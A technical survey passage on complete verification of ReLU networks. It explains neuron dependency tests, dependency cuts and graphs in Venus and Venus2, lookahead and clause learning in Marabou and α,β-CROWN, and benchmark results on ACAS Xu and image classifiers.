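| Dependency | z_i where z_j = 0 | z_j where z_i = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| i active forces j inactive | upper bound below 0 | upper bound below 0 |
| i inactive forces j active | lower bound above 0 | lower bound above 0 |
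| i active forces j active | upper bound below 0 | lower bound above 0 |
| i inactive forces j inactive | lower bound above 0 | upper bound below 0 |

The test works because the reachable pairs (z_i, z_j) form a convex set, so the line segment between any two of them stays inside the set. In the first hidden layer, the set is convex because both values are linear functions of the inputs, plus constants, and the inputs fill a box.

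In the third type, z_i is negative wherever z_j is zero, so no pair with z_i ≥ 0 has z_j = 0. The pairs with z_i ≥ 0 also form a convex set, and a convex set that never meets the line z_j = 0 lies entirely on one side of it. Some of these pairs have z_i = 0, since an unstable neuron's input passes through zero, and z_j is positive there. So z_j is positive in all of them, which means j is active whenever i is. The same argument works for the other three types.

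In later layers, the reachable pairs may not form a convex set. The verifier therefore encloses the previous layer's outputs in a box, which produces a convex set containing every reachable pair. If this larger set has no points in a quadrant, the network can't reach that quadrant either.

### The four-neuron network and contraposition

In the four-neuron network, a receives x₁ + x₂ + 0.6 and b receives x₁ − 0.5, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Where a's input is zero, x₁ equals −0.6 − x₂, which is at most 0.4, so b's input is at most −0.1. Where b's input is zero, x₁ is 0.5 and a's input is 1.1 + x₂, which is at least 0.1. By the third row of the table, a must therefore be active whenever b is. The same calculation with x₁ and x₂ swapped shows that a must also be active whenever c is.

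No other pair of neurons is dependent. When b's input is zero, c's input can still be anywhere from −1.5 to 0.5, so neither neuron's state forces the other's. Neuron d shares no input with the others.

With n unstable neurons, a single dependency rules out a quarter of the 2^n patterns. Here the first rules out the four patterns in which b is active and a is inactive, and the second rules out the four in which c is active and a is inactive. Two patterns are in both groups, so 10 of the 16 remain. Each of these occurs for some input.

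Every dependency also holds in reverse with both states negated, by contraposition. If b being active forces a to be active, then a being inactive forces b to be inactive, because an active b would have made a active. Both dependencies mean that the same quadrant is empty, and swapping i and j in the table turns the conditions for one into the conditions for the other. A verifier that finds one therefore needs no further computation to find the other.

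Contraposition also explains the mistake in the two-neuron example from *Learning to Split*, where the neurons receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂. *Learning to Split* finds that if the first neuron is inactive, the second must be too, but misses the contrapositive, that if the second is active, the first must be too.

A simple verifier would miss this dependency too. If it only passes intervals forward from the inputs, adding the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 leaves the interval of 2x₁ at [−2, 2]. To find the dependency, the verifier has to use the constraint to shrink the range of x₁, or store the contrapositive of the dependency it found in the other direction.

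### What interval arithmetic can miss

Botoeva and colleagues state their dependency test as an "if and only if" condition, but they compute its bounds with interval arithmetic. These bounds can be loose, so the test may miss a dependency, though any dependency it finds is real. Missing one makes the search longer but never makes the answer wrong.

One reason is that interval arithmetic has no natural way to use the condition z_j = 0. Applied directly to b = x₁ − 0.5, it returns an upper bound of 0.5 whether or not a's input is zero. The verifier has to use the condition first, for instance by replacing x₁ with −0.6 − x₂, which turns b into −1.1 − x₂ and gives the correct bound of −0.1. Replacing x₂ instead wouldn't help, because x₂ doesn't appear in b. More generally, the verifier can subtract a multiple t of z_j from z_i before computing the bound. This doesn't change z_i where z_j = 0,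 and on a box the best t, which is 1 for a and b, gives the exact bound.

The strict inequalities in the table also make the test miss some dependencies. In the example from *Learning to Split*, both neurons receive zero when x₁ and x₂ are zero, so the relevant bounds are exactly 0 and the test fails even though the dependency holds. But if the test simply allowed equality, two neurons that receive x and −x would pass it for all four types of dependency, even though one being active does not force the other to be active.

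In later layers, the box around the previous layer's outputs also discards how those outputs are related. Suppose a single input x ranges from −1 to 1, neuron p receives x − 0.2 and neuron q receives −x − 0.2. Their outputs, h_p and h_q, each range from 0 to 0.8, but at most one of the two neurons can be active. If two neurons in the next layer receive h_p − 0.4 and h_q − 0.4, they can therefore never both be active. The test finds no dependency between them because the box allows h_p and h_q to be 0.8 at the same time.

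### From one layer to the next

Between consecutive layers, a neuron can force another through the weight W that connects them. Suppose neuron i has an output of at most u_i, and neuron j in the next layer has pre-activation bounds l_j and u_j. When i is inactive its output is zero, so its contribution disappears from those bounds. Botoeva and colleagues use this to derive two tests:

i inactive forces j inactive if u_j − W·u_i ≤ 0,

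i inactive forces j active if l_j − W·u_i ≥ 0.

The first can succeed only if W is positive and the second only if W is negative, since otherwise the subtraction moves the bound the wrong way. In the paper's example, j receives the output of one neuron, which is between 0 and 2, minus the output of i, which is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on j's input is therefore −1. Fixing i inactive raises it to −1 + 1 = 0, which makes j active. (The figure's caption says "inactive", but the calculation in the text is right.)

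The subtraction is valid only if u_j and l_j are sums of the limits on the previous layer's outputs, a condition the published lemma leaves implicit. Suppose neuron s receives h_p + h_q − 0.5. Adding the limits gives an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and subtracting p's share leaves 0.3, so p inactive doesn't force s inactive. A more precise method, which accounts for p and q never being active together, would give an upper bound of 0.3. Subtracting 0.8 from that gives −0.5, which implies that p inactive forces s inactive. This is false, because at x = −1, p is inactive and s receives 0.3. A verifier that made this mistake could discard a real counterexample.

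There is no matching test for an active neuron. Fixing i active leaves its output anywhere between 0 and u_i, as before, so interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for the next layer. The paper therefore lists no dependencies of this kind, but networks can have them. For example, if p is active, q is inactive, so a next-layer neuron that receives h_q − 0.4 is inactive too. A verifier can still find this dependency by chaining the intra-layer dependency between p and q to the inter-layer dependency between q and the next-layer neuron.

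Fixing one neuron's state can force that of another more than one layer later without deciding any neuron in between. Dependencies between consecutive layers therefore don't cover all those between more distant ones, although Botoeva and colleagues also argue that they do. They cover only the cases where each forced state forces the next. Suppose that fixing a neuron as inactive lowers the upper bounds of two neurons in the next layer from 1.5 to 0.5, and that a neuron in the layer after that receives the sum of their outputs minus 2. Both middle neurons remain undecided, but the upper bound of the last one falls from 1 to −1, so it is inactive. To detect this, the verifier has to recompute the bounds after fixing the first neuron.

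### Dependency cuts

Venus passes what it finds to the MILP solver as cuts, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations without removing any real solution. Write δ for a neuron's yes/no variable, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The four types then become

- δ_i + δ_j ≤ 1 if i active forces j inactive;
- δ_i + δ_j ≥ 1 if i inactive forces j active;
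- δ_i ≤ δ_j if i active forces j active;
- δ_j ≤ δ_i if i inactive forces j inactive.

The cuts for the four-neuron network are δ_b ≤ δ_a and δ_c ≤ δ_a. They don't improve the first bound of 3.35, because the relaxed problem can set δ_a to 1 while a's input is zero. Once the solver fixes a as inactive, the cuts force δ_b and δ_c to 0, and the bound in that child falls to 3.00 even if the solver keeps the old triangles for b and c. With the cuts, a proof that splits a first needs four leaves, compared with at least six without cuts or new bounds. A proof that splits b first and then c needs three leaves with or without the cuts.

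Venus looks for dependencies repeatedly during the search because few exist at the start, when most neurons are unstable and one neuron's state seldom determines another's. As the solver fixes more states, the bounds tighten and new dependencies appear. At each analysis, Venus sets the outputs of the neurons fixed as inactive to zero, recomputes the remaining bounds, applies both tests and adds the resulting cuts.

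A dependency found this way may hold only under the states fixed so far, so its cut must have no effect elsewhere in the tree. Botoeva and colleagues add one term to the larger side of the inequality for each fixed state. The term is 0 where the neuron still has that state and 1 where it has the other. In the small network with p, q and s, suppose the solver has fixed p inactive. The upper bound on s is then 0.3, and subtracting q's share of 0.8 shows that q inactive forces s inactive. The cut is

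δ_s ≤ δ_p + δ_q.

In any branch where p is active, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the cut excludes nothing. Where p is inactive, the cut reduces to δ_s ≤ δ_q.

Botoeva and colleagues give the running time of one analysis as proportional to k·s², roughly the number of neuron pairs, where k is the number of layers and s is the size of the largest layer. A layer of 512 unstable neurons has 130,816 pairs, and the intra-layer test needs a calculation over all the layer's inputs for each pair. The test between consecutive layers needs only one multiplication and one subtraction per pair.

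### What dependencies contributed in Venus

Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect on 100 MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, a perturbation radius of 0.05 and a limit of one hour per image. They switched Venus's dependency cuts, input splitting and "ideal cuts" on and off separately. Ideal cuts describe each ReLU more tightly by using the ranges of its individual inputs.

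| Configuration | Solved | Total time | Mean time on images that every version solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MILP encoding | 98 | 13,555 s | 38.15 s |
| Intra-layer dependencies only | 98 | 10,427 s | 33.03 s |
| Inter-layer dependencies only | 99 | 8,561 s | 30.06 s |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 9,729 s | 25.81 s |
| Input splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 8,278 s | 36.75 s |
| All methods | 100 | 5,953 s | 26.52 s |

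On the 97 images that every version solved, using both inter-layer and intra-layer dependencies was fastest, with a mean time 32% below that of the plain encoding. Inter-layer dependencies alone reduced it by 21% and intra-layer dependencies alone by 13%, so the two kinds seem to help largely independently. Inter-layer dependencies alone had a lower total time than both kinds together, but the difference comes from one image. The version with both kinds timed out twice and the inter-layer version once, and the totals are consistent with counting each timeout as a full hour.

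The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both versions solved all 100 images, so no timeouts distort the totals. Adding dependencies to the other two methods reduced the total time by 28%. But dependencies did little to increase the number of images Venus could solve, since the plain encoding already solved 98 and ideal cuts without dependencies solved all 100.

The gain also depends on how often the analysis runs. Venus runs it from callbacks, points at which the solver pauses to let outside code intervene. Botoeva and colleagues tried rates from about one analysis per 200 callbacks to one per 10,000 and got the best results at roughly one per 4,000 to 7,000. Running the analysis more often takes more time and adds more cuts, which also slow the solver, but running it less often misses chances to shrink the search.

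Venus ran on the ACAS Xu networks with its dependency analysis switched off, so its results there are not evidence that the analysis helps. Splitting the five inputs was enough to make many neurons in those networks stable.

With cuts, how the information is used depends on the solver. According to *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, it is often more effective to remove the yes/no variables of forced neurons, as Venus2 does when it chooses splits by dependency. The developers' description of Venus2 in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists both uses.

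### Finding forced states by trial

A verifier can fix one neuron's state and check which other neurons become stable, instead of testing pairs. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) do this for both states of every unstable neuron before the search begins. Each trial needs only one quick bounding pass and can find forced neurons in any later layer, including those that the tests for consecutive layers miss. Davis and Wu store each result as a logical clause, "i is not in this state or j is in that one", which also covers the contrapositive. At every subproblem, a Boolean logic solver checks whether the fixed states contradict the stored clauses.

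Their trials also use the property, which makes them much more powerful than a test of the input region alone. In the four-neuron network, y must be at least 3.2 in any counterexample. The upper bound on y falls below 3.2 when b or c is fixed active, or when a or d is fixed inactive, so a counterexample cannot have any of these states. If the bounding pass is as tight as the triangle relaxation, eight trials fix all four neurons. The one remaining pattern has an upper bound of 3.00, which proves the property without a split.

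Testing both states of neuron i can also determine the state of another neuron j. If j becomes active in both cases, it is always active. Davis and colleagues prove this rule in their work on lookahead, but apply it only in Marabou. The bounding method in α,β-CROWN chooses the slope of each neuron's lower linear bound based on the neuron's interval, so a narrower interval can occasionally produce looser bounds in later layers.

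Davis and Wu added their method to both verifiers. The last column of the table gives the share of logical checks that closed a subproblem, averaged over the runs that used those checks.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved without, with | Share of time spent on trials | Checks that closed a subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99, 124 | 2.6% | 1% |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102, 137 | 19.2% | 1% |
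| Marabou, safeNLP | 242, 266 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91, 92 | 0.2% | 6% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88, 90 | 0.4% | 4% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95, 97 | 2.0% | 2% |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 6.0% | 7% |

Marabou gained far more than α,β-CROWN, but on safeNLP it found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to a chance change in search order. The results don't isolate the value of dependencies, because the method also uses the trials to tighten pre-activation bounds and shorten other cuts. Both verifiers already had cuts that exclude combinations of states found impossible earlier in the search; those in α,β-CROWN come from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025). Removing an unnecessary state from such a cut makes it apply to more subproblems.

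These combinations can involve any number of neurons, so they generalise dependencies, which exclude combinations of two. Elsaleh and colleagues store them as conflict clauses and reuse them in later questions about the same network, which sped up Marabou by a factor of up to 1.9. A stored clause remains valid if the new question covers a smaller input region and the same or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. A dependency derived from the input region alone is easier to reuse because it doesn't depend on the property. If a verifier finds such a dependency while comparing the scores for 7 and 1, it can reuse it when comparing 7 with the other eight digits, and for any smaller perturbation of the same picture.

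## Branching on the neuron that fixes the most others

Botoeva and colleagues' tool, Venus, leaves the choice of splits to the MILP solver. Its successor, Venus2, uses the dependencies to choose the splits itself. Kouvaros and Lomuscio want each split to fix as many neurons as possible, so that the solver has fewer binary variables to decide.

### From a graph of states to smaller problems

Venus2 first builds a dependency graph. Each unstable neuron has two vertices, one for each state, and an arrow runs from one vertex to another if the first state forces the second. The graph for the four-neuron network has eight vertices and four arrows. Two arrows run to "a active", one from "b active" and one from "c active". By contraposition, the other two run from "a inactive" to "b inactive" and "c inactive".

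A depth-first search from each vertex then finds every state reachable along the arrows. The dependency degree of a neuron is the number of states reachable from its active vertex plus the number reachable from its inactive vertex. Here a has degree 2, b and c have degree 1, and d has degree 0. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also count the two starting vertices, which adds 2 to every degree and leaves the ranking unchanged.

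Following chains can reveal dependencies that the pairwise tests miss. In the small network where p and q can never both be active, let v and w be the next-layer neurons that receive h_p − 0.4 and h_q − 0.4. If v is active, p must be active, so q and therefore w are inactive. The intra-layer test misses this dependency between v and w, but the search finds it as long as the graph includes the contrapositives.

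Venus2 splits the neuron with the highest degree. In each child, it fixes that neuron in one state, along with every neuron the search reached from that state. It repeats this up to a set branching depth, then encodes each remaining subproblem as a MILP. A depth of 4 gives at most 16 subproblems and a depth of 7 at most 128, and the solver can work on them in parallel.

A neuron fixed active gets h = z, and a neuron fixed inactive gets h = 0. If the inactive neuron is the one Venus2 split, the encoding also needs z ≤ 0, since otherwise the solver could set h to zero where the real neuron is active. Its dependants don't need this constraint, because the dependency already guarantees it. The published encoding has no matching z ≥ 0 for a neuron split active, although the same reasoning requires one. Without it, the active child of a in the four-neuron network would allow x₁ = x₂ = −1, where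 −a is 1.4, and the solver could report y = 4.4 as a violation. This problem doesn't arise if the solver's variable for h can't be negative, which is a common default.

### Contradictory branches and completeness

Sometimes the search from one state reaches both states of some neuron. No input can satisfy both, so Venus2 discards the child that fixes the starting state without passing it to the solver. For example, if we add a neuron r with input h_p + h_q − 1, interval arithmetic puts that input between −1 and 0.6, so r looks unstable. But r can be active only if p and q are both active, and p being active forces q to be inactive. The active child of r is therefore empty, and r is inactive for every input.

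The contradiction also gives r a degree of 5, because the search from r active reaches both states of p, both states of q and r inactive. The degrees of p and q are only 3, so the rule would split r first. This is a reasonable choice, because one child can be discarded immediately and the other has one fewer unstable neuron.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove by induction on the depth that Venus2 is complete even though it stops branching at a fixed depth. Each split covers both states of the chosen neuron, fixing the dependants excludes no real input, and the MILP solver solves the remaining subproblems. A missed dependency can't cause a wrong answer, because the dependent neuron keeps its yes/no variable and the solver branches on it if necessary. The rule also never has to select neurons without dependencies, such as d.

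### How much computation a choice takes

For a network with L layers of at most S neurons, the graph has on the order of L·S² arrows. Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow up to S² operations to test for each arrow, so building the graph takes O(L·S⁴) time. Searching from each of the L·S neurons takes O(L²·S³) time, since each search can follow every arrow. Choosing each neuron to split therefore takes O(L·S³·(L + S)) time, and branching to depth k takes O(2^k·L·S³·(L + S)). The paper also describes building the graph as quadratic, but only the number of pairs to test is quadratic.

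On a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the searches account for 6/262 of the bound, or about 2%. The bound ignores constant factors, but it suggests that building the graph takes far longer than searching it, so Venus2 can save the most time by building fewer graphs.

### Fewer undecided neurons can still mean a longer proof

On the four-neuron network, the rule picks a. Splitting a leaves one unstable neuron, d, in the inactive child and three in the active child. Splitting b leaves two and three, and splitting d leaves three and three. Splitting a first therefore leaves at most 2 + 8 = 10 activation patterns, compared with 12 for b and 16 for d. Although a is the best choice by this count, the shortest proof that starts with a has four leaves, while the shortest that starts with b has three.

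The count is misleading because a verifier closes a subproblem as soon as the bound is good enough, however many neurons are still unstable, so it doesn't examine every pattern. The active child of b closes immediately even though c and d are unstable. The active child of a needs two more splits, while the inactive child of b needs only one, although both have three unstable neurons. The work left depends on whether the unstable neurons include those whose relaxation error blocks the proof, which here are b and c.

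After the split on a, neither child has any dependencies left, so the rule has no basis for choosing another neuron. The MILP solver proves the inactive child without branching. In the active child, it has to find the splits on b and c using its own branching rules.

The dependency degree can also be a poor guide to the number of patterns, because it adds up the neurons fixed in the two children. Suppose 20 neurons are unstable. Splitting one of them fixes ten others in one child and none in the other, for a degree of 10. Splitting another fixes four in one child and five in the other, for a degree of 9. The rule selects the first split, which leaves up to 2⁹ + 2¹⁹ = 524,800 patterns. The second, more balanced split leaves at most 2¹⁵ + 2¹⁴ = 49,152, less than a tenth as many.

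### Reusing the graph, delaying the branching and limiting its depth

Venus2 reuses one graph for several splits and builds a new one, with new bounds, only when no remaining neuron in the old graph has a dependency. This is safe because a dependency that holds throughout a region also holds in any part of it. However, the old graph may lack dependencies that appear after a split.

The table adds a single-threaded version to the comparison with and without graph reuse. It gives the number of images verified out of 25 and the mean time on the MNIST problems from the random-branching test.

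| Network | Standard Venus2 | New graph for every split | One thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 6.6 s | 25, 6.0 s |
| 4 layers | 25, 383 s | 24, 472 s | 24, 501 s |
| 6 layers | 25, 606 s | 17, 1,097 s | 21, 1,154 s |

On the 6-layer network, disabling graph reuse lost eight images, while using one processor core instead of four lost only four. On the 2-layer network, the difference probably comes from very few images. Kouvaros and Lomuscio list what appears to be the number of images on which branching started: 2 for the 2-layer network, 23 for the 4-layer network and 24 for the 6-layer one. If that reading is right, rebuilding the graph added an average of about 48 seconds per image for those two images.

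Venus2 starts branching on so few images because it first gives the whole problem to the MILP solver and branches itself only if the solver explores more than a set number of nodes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call the component that controls this the branch monitor. The threshold was 500 nodes for ACAS Xu and the 6-layer MNIST network, 5,000 for the 4-layer network and 10,000 for the 2-layer one. If the threshold is too low, Venus2 wastes time on dependency analysis for problems the solver would soon finish, and if it is too high, Venus2 delays branching where it would help. Intermediate thresholds worked best on the 6-layer network with a radius of 0.02, which gives a mixture of easy and hard problems.

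Intermediate branching depths also worked best on the 4-layer network with a radius of 0.05. A shallow tree leaves useful dependencies unused. Each further level may double the number of MILPs, and eventually no high-degree neurons are left to split. The paper gives the results for both settings only as plots. The depth experiment ran on a 20-core machine, while the main results used a four-core one. More cores may favour greater depth because they can solve more subproblems at once.

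The main experiments used a depth of 4 for the 2-layer and 4-layer networks and 7 for the 6-layer network and ACAS Xu. Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't say how to choose either setting for a new network, so a user may have to tune them to get comparable results.

### Counting fixed neurons by simulation in Marabou

A verifier can also simulate a split and count the neurons it fixes. This takes more computation per neuron than following arrows in a finished graph, but it finds neurons that become stable only through the combined effect of several others. Davis and colleagues use this method in the Marabou version of their lookahead. Unlike the dependency degree, their score, pq/(p + q + 1) for p and q neurons fixed in the two children, favours balanced splits.

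Marabou simulates ten candidates for each decision. The published score for choosing them, max(u/l, l/u), favors lopsided intervals, although it is meant to favor those most nearly symmetric around zero. Both ratios are negative, so the maximum is −1 for the interval [−1, 1] and −0.1 for [−1, 10], which ranks the second neuron higher. Using the minimum instead would give the intended order.

As in α,β-CROWN, each simulation covers two levels of splits, but Marabou applies its formula to the second level first and then to the resulting scores. If the second splits fix 3 and 6 neurons below one child and 2 and 2 below the other, the two children score 1.8 and 0.8, and the candidate scores 1.44/3.6 = 0.4. If any of the four counts is zero, the candidate scores zero.

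Marabou uses lookahead for the top five levels of the tree and the existing rule below them. Davis and colleagues tested this with BaBSR and with pseudo-impact, Marabou's own rule. Pseudo-impact favours ReLUs with a large estimated effect on the current solution's total violation of the ReLU constraints. The table shows how many problems each version solved in 30 minutes. NAP is a set of properties defined by neuron activation patterns, and NN4Sys contains networks built for use in computer systems.

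| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR: alone, with lookahead | Pseudo-impact: alone, with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30, 47 | 19, 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80, 80 | 82, 94 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 500 | 183, 192 | 130, 141 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 500 | 370, 369 | 405, 407 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 500 | 281, 286 | 298, 295 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 500 | 248, 254 | 240, 240 |

Across all 2,355 problems, lookahead raised the number solved by 2 to 3%, from 1,192 to 1,228 with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 with pseudo-impact. The largest relative gain, 57% on NAP, depends on the settings. Davis and colleagues varied the "lookahead depth", which, judging by the values, seems to mean the number of levels that use lookahead. Marabou solved 30 NAP problems without lookahead, 36 with 1, 4, 6 or 8 levels, 47 with 5 levels and 45 with 10, so 36 is a more typical result than 47. The irregular pattern suggests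 that a few early choices can determine whether Marabou solves a group of similar problems.

Simulation makes easy problems slower. On one easy NAP problem, the total time rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, of which lookahead took 2.17. But on a hard NN4Sys problem, lookahead took 7 seconds and reduced the total from 538 seconds to 66. Unlike Venus2, Marabou starts the slow analysis before it is clear whether a problem is hard.

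### Fixing neurons with the bounds from both cases

The simulations also let Marabou fix any neuron that takes the same state in both cases. For each neuron other than the one it split, Marabou keeps the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. When several candidates give different intervals for the same neuron, Marabou can keep the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

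Neuron fixing explains the improvement on NN4Sys with BaBSR. Lookahead reduced the mean time from 127 seconds to 115, but without neuron fixing it took 148 seconds. All three versions solved 80 problems. On this benchmark, the new choice of splits therefore saved time only when combined with the extra bounds. On NAP, neuron fixing did not change the number of problems solved.

Davis and colleagues call this step unsound with α-CROWN, the bounding method of α,β-CROWN, because its bounds can become looser after a split. Suppose a neuron has output h and its input z lies between l = −2 and u = 1.5. A common rule uses the lower line h ≥ 0 when −l is larger than u. A later neuron that receives h + 0.5 therefore has a lower bound of 0.5 and is active. If a split narrows the interval to [−1, 1.5], the rule switches to h ≥ z. The later neuron's lower bound falls to −0.5, and the neuron becomes unstable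 again.

This breaks their theorem's guarantee that the new bounds are never worse than the old ones, but the step is still sound. Both −0.5 and 0.5 are valid lower bounds, and a valid but loose bound can't fix a neuron in the wrong state. The verifier only has to keep the old bound wherever it is tighter. Davis and Wu later proved that the combined interval is sound whenever the bounds for the two cases are, and they use it with α-CROWN. On their four image benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, it tightened an average of 0.25 to 0.35 bounds per neuron tested.

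### Learning from closed subproblems

A verifier can also store a conflict clause for each subproblem it closes. The clause is most useful if it leaves out splits that the proof didn't need.

In the altered four-neuron network, where d has a weight of only 0.1, splitting d first normally doubles the proof from three leaves to six. Suppose the verifier begins with d active. It closes the case where b is active, then the case where c is active, and finally the case where both are inactive. None of these proofs depends on the state of d. If the learned clauses leave d out, they rule out b being active, c being active, and both being inactive. No assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the verifier has proved the property after three leaves and doesn't need to examine the child with d inactive.

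Logic solvers have long used conflict-driven clause learning, and *DeepCDCL* (2024) added it to Marabou, solving extra linear programs to shorten the clauses. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra programs by using the proof that closes a subproblem. This proof is a weighted sum of equations and bounds that adds up to a contradiction. PICID traces each bound in the sum to its source and includes in the clause only the splits that contributed.

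On the properties that every tested version proved, Marabou took 1.6 to 3.9 times as long on average as PICID, depending on the benchmark. PICID also raised the number of proofs from 209 to 246 on safeNLP and from 165 to 209 on MNIST, but on MNIST it found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou found 35. These gains may not come from learning alone, because PICID also combines Marabou's branching rule with VSIDS, a rule from logic solvers that favours variables appearing in recently learned clauses. Isac and colleagues don't test the two changes separately.

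*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* describes a method, used in α,β-CROWN, that turns each closed subproblem into an inequality on the yes/no variables. For a subproblem with b and d active, the inequality is δ_b + δ_d ≤ 1. The method then tries to remove the less influential neurons from the inequality and adds the result to the relaxation in every other subproblem. This can improve a bound even where the verifier has not yet split b or d. Before the main search, the method also builds many shallow trees to collect inequalities that a single tree would miss.

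The lookahead lemmas of Davis and Wu form a graph of dependencies between neuron states, like the one in Venus2, but they use it to close subproblems and shorten learned clauses, not to choose the next split. When the search has permanently fixed more neurons, they repeat the lookahead trials, because the tighter bounds may reveal new dependencies. The baseline in the table is each verifier with its existing method for learning from closed subproblems.

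| Verifier and benchmark | Mean subproblems: without, with lemmas | Mean time per proof: without, with lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 1,724, 795 | 142.2 s, 75.6 s |
| Marabou, MNIST | 16, 13 | 12.8 s, 37.7 s |
| Marabou, safeNLP | 3,983, 2,309 | 42.5 s, 25.9 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 2,447, 1,583 | 5.1 s, 4.3 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 4,434, 2,713 | 13.3 s, 10.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 9,096, 2,652 | 17.9 s, 16.1 s |
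| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 1,684, 1,763 | 31.0 s, 30.0 s |

The averages don't always cover the same problems, because the version with lemmas proved more properties on every benchmark. This probably explains the longer mean time on MNIST, where Marabou proved 35 more with lemmas. Its MNIST proofs needed only about 13 subproblems on average, which leaves little for learned clauses to remove. Most of the improvement there probably came from combining the bounds from the trials, which tightened about 1,000 bounds per problem. On CNN-B-Adv, the number of subproblems fell by 71% but the time by only 10%, so the eliminated subproblems may have been quick to solve.

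Elsaleh and colleagues tested reusing clauses across verification queries when searching for the largest perturbation radius at which an image classifier is still robust. The search tries a series of radii, and each query inherits clauses only from queries with larger radii. On 1,000 MNIST images, reusing clauses raised the number of radii found within the time limit from 160 to 185 and reduced the mean time from 316 seconds to 234. Inherited clauses closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron only about eight times per image.

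The gain was larger when Elsaleh and colleagues split a hard question into subquestions by dividing its input region, and passed the original question's clauses to each subquestion. On 491 questions about a neural network meant to certify the safety of a spacecraft docking controller, the mean time fell from 84 seconds to 44, although inherited clauses took effect fewer than twice per question.

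## Speed on collision-avoidance and image benchmarks

Most published running times for complete verifiers come from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, and from image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands. Many of these figures come from comparisons of whole tools, which differ in much more than how they choose which ReLU to split.

### What the benchmarks test

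ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with five inputs describing the aircraft's state, 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, and five outputs. Four of the ten standard properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and the competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

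A proof covers the property's whole region, but it concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment. Whether a series of such advice keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft respond and move. CORA's developers call checking this closed-loop verification, and the competition's ACAS Xu queries do not cover it. In 2021 the best tools proved 138 of the 186 queries and found counterexamples to 47. Each counterexample is a situation where the network breaks a stated rule, though it does not necessarily end in a collision.

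The image tasks test robustness. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 inputs, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. Each proof holds for only one image and one radius. It does not cover changes in contrast, scale or rotation, which König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) treat as a separate kind of verification in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. The share of images proved robust does not measure accuracy, because testers usually start from images that the network already classifies correctly.

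The radius largely determines how hard the task is. Botoeva and colleagues ran Venus on 100 MNIST images at radii from 0.01 to 0.2 and found it slowest between 0.05 and 0.07. Proofs are easy at smaller radii because the pre-activation bounds are tight, and counterexamples are common at larger radii. In between, the bounds are loose but counterexamples are still rare. The popular MNIST radius of 0.05 is therefore in the hardest range, at least for Venus and that network.

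Some benchmark designers deliberately select difficult problems. For the 2021 competition, the team behind OVAL, a verifier from Oxford, set a separate radius for each CIFAR-10 image. They found the largest radius at which an attack failed to find a counterexample and the smallest at which a simple relaxation failed to prove robustness, then chose a radius two thirds of the way from the smaller to the larger. For a set of harder colour images still in use in 2026, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that a basic relaxation could verify. Such sets are good for comparing verifiers, but the share of their images that a tool proves robust does not estimate the classifier's overall robustness.

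### Five inputs or thousands of pixels

Input splitting works much better for networks with five inputs than for images with hundreds of pixels, where one cut hardly narrows the region. Venus splits inputs first, then passes each resulting box to a MILP solver, which splits neurons. To choose an input, it tries halving each input's range, computes the share of neurons that are stable in each half, and picks the input with the highest average.

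Botoeva and colleagues use a score to decide when to stop:

score(p, d) = (r(p) − r(P))/d^(1/m).

Here r is the share of stable neurons, P is the original problem, p is a subproblem at depth d, and m is a parameter set to 20 for ACAS Xu and 4 for images. Venus splits p only if the average score of its two halves is higher than p's own score. Suppose 10% of the neurons were stable at the start, 35% are stable at depth 4, and another split would raise this to an average of 36%. With m = 20, the score would rise from 0.233 to 0.240, so Venus would split p. With m = 4, the score would fall from 0.177 to 0.174, so Venus would pass p to the solver instead. A separate cutoff stops splitting once enough neurons are stable.

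The results fit this division of labour. NSVerify, a plain MILP tool without input splitting, solved 6 of 172 ACAS Xu queries in the 2020 tests, while Venus solved 170 with its dependency analysis switched off. Venus also computes tighter bounds, so input splitting may not explain the whole difference. On MNIST, adding only input splitting to the plain MILP encoding left the number of solved images at 98 and raised the mean time from 38.2 to 42.6 seconds on images that every version solved. Total time still fell by 16%, so splitting evidently helped on a few hard images.

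OVAL follows the same pattern. It uses Filtered Smart Branching to choose which neurons to split when a network has many inputs, and it can switch to input splitting when the network has few.

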